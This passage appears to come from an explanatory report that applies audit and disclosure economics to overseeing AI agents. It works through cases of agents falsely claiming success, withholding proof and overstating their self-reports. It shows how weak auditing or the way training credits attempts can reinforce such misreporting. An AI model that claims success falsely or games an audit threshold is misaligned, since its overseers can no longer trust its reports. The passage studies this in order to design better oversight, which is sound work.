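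Receivers didn't presume the worst about omissions either. In the larger games, three of the five receiver models assumed the missing facts had close to their average values overall. Some of this leniency was justified, because a sender could have omitted a fact to save the cost of stating it. People made a similar mistake in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, so replacing a lenient human overseer with a language model may not provide the scepticism that full disclosure requires.

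In the audit game from the third view, models responded to incentives mainly when Zhang and colleagues wrote out the payoffs. The researchers also let models play repeated rounds and see their scores, and reports across all five models shifted in the direction the theory predicts. The shift was clearest for the two strongest models in longer games, where they could keep track of their scores. So to get a deployed agent to respond to a rule, an overseer should state what each report will earn instead of leaving the agent to calculate it from the rule.

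*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) adds effort to the audit calculation and applies the calculation in a setting that uses language models. If an honest report takes more effort than a misleading one, the overseer has to catch a larger share of misleading reports to make honesty the better choice for the agent. An honest report on a file review may require reading 40 more files, so the extra effort could matter more than the size of the reward.

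### Predicting choices and predicting what training reinforces

An overseer can use the economic theory to predict what a deployed model will choose, but only if the model knows the truth, believes the rule and compares the payoffs. The evidence on all three is mixed. A developer can also use the theory to predict which reports training will make more common, and the model doesn't have to meet any of these conditions for that. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can consistently take actions that earn high reward without having any internal concept of reward.

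Under the third view's payoffs, an agent earns 1 for an accepted success claim, 0 for admitting failure and −4 for a caught lie. A false claim therefore earns 0.5 on average if the overseer catches one lie in ten (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), and −0.5 if it catches three in ten.

In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of a false claim over an admission by *e*^(0.1Δ), where Δ is the average payoff of a false claim minus that of an admission. Suppose an agent initially claims success on half of the tasks it fails. After 50 rounds, that share rises to 92% if the overseer catches one false claim in ten, stays at 50% if it catches one in five, and falls to 8% if it catches three in ten. A strategic agent would also be indifferent between lying and admitting failure at one in five. Training produces the same threshold in an agent that calculates nothing and may not know about the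 audits.

The same reasoning applies to missing proof. If a scoring program gives 0.01 for each receipt, an agent that shows 60 receipts scores 0.6 and one that withholds them scores nothing. Training therefore reinforces showing receipts, even if the agent has no idea what an overseer would infer from missing ones. The developer doesn't need to announce the rule but has to enforce it on the runs it scores.

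Training can also favour false claims when the reward doesn't depend on what the model reports. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds four times and says "done", fails three times and says "done", and fails three times and admits it. Each success scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.4. If training credits each attempt with its score minus that average, "done" receives 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 in total, while admissions receive −1.2 because they occur only in failed attempts. Feng and colleagues found that the credit disfavoured admissions in all 517 relevant groups of attempts they examined, though their models' average admission rate fell only slightly.

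Selecting for good results doesn't make reports more accurate either. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan and Zhou (2026) had language models propose guesses in a word game that gave each guess an exact rank. Later guesses built on earlier ones that were chosen either by rank or at random. In 12,249 self-reports, the models overstated how often they would reach the top 100 by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. Choosing the better guesses did not detectably improve the reports' accuracy. The search didn't retrain the models, but it too used a selection rule that ignores honesty, which gives honest reports no direct advantage.

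These predictions hold only for tasks similar to those in training. Suppose a developer trains an agent on reviews of 20 files and scores its reports against the system's records. The theory can predict which reports will become more common on those reviews, but it doesn't show whether the agent has learned to list the files it skipped, to please a grader, or to produce a report that happened to be true for 20 files. Each of these could lead to a different report on 500 files, so the developer has to test the larger job separately, including runs in which the agent has no reason to expect a check.
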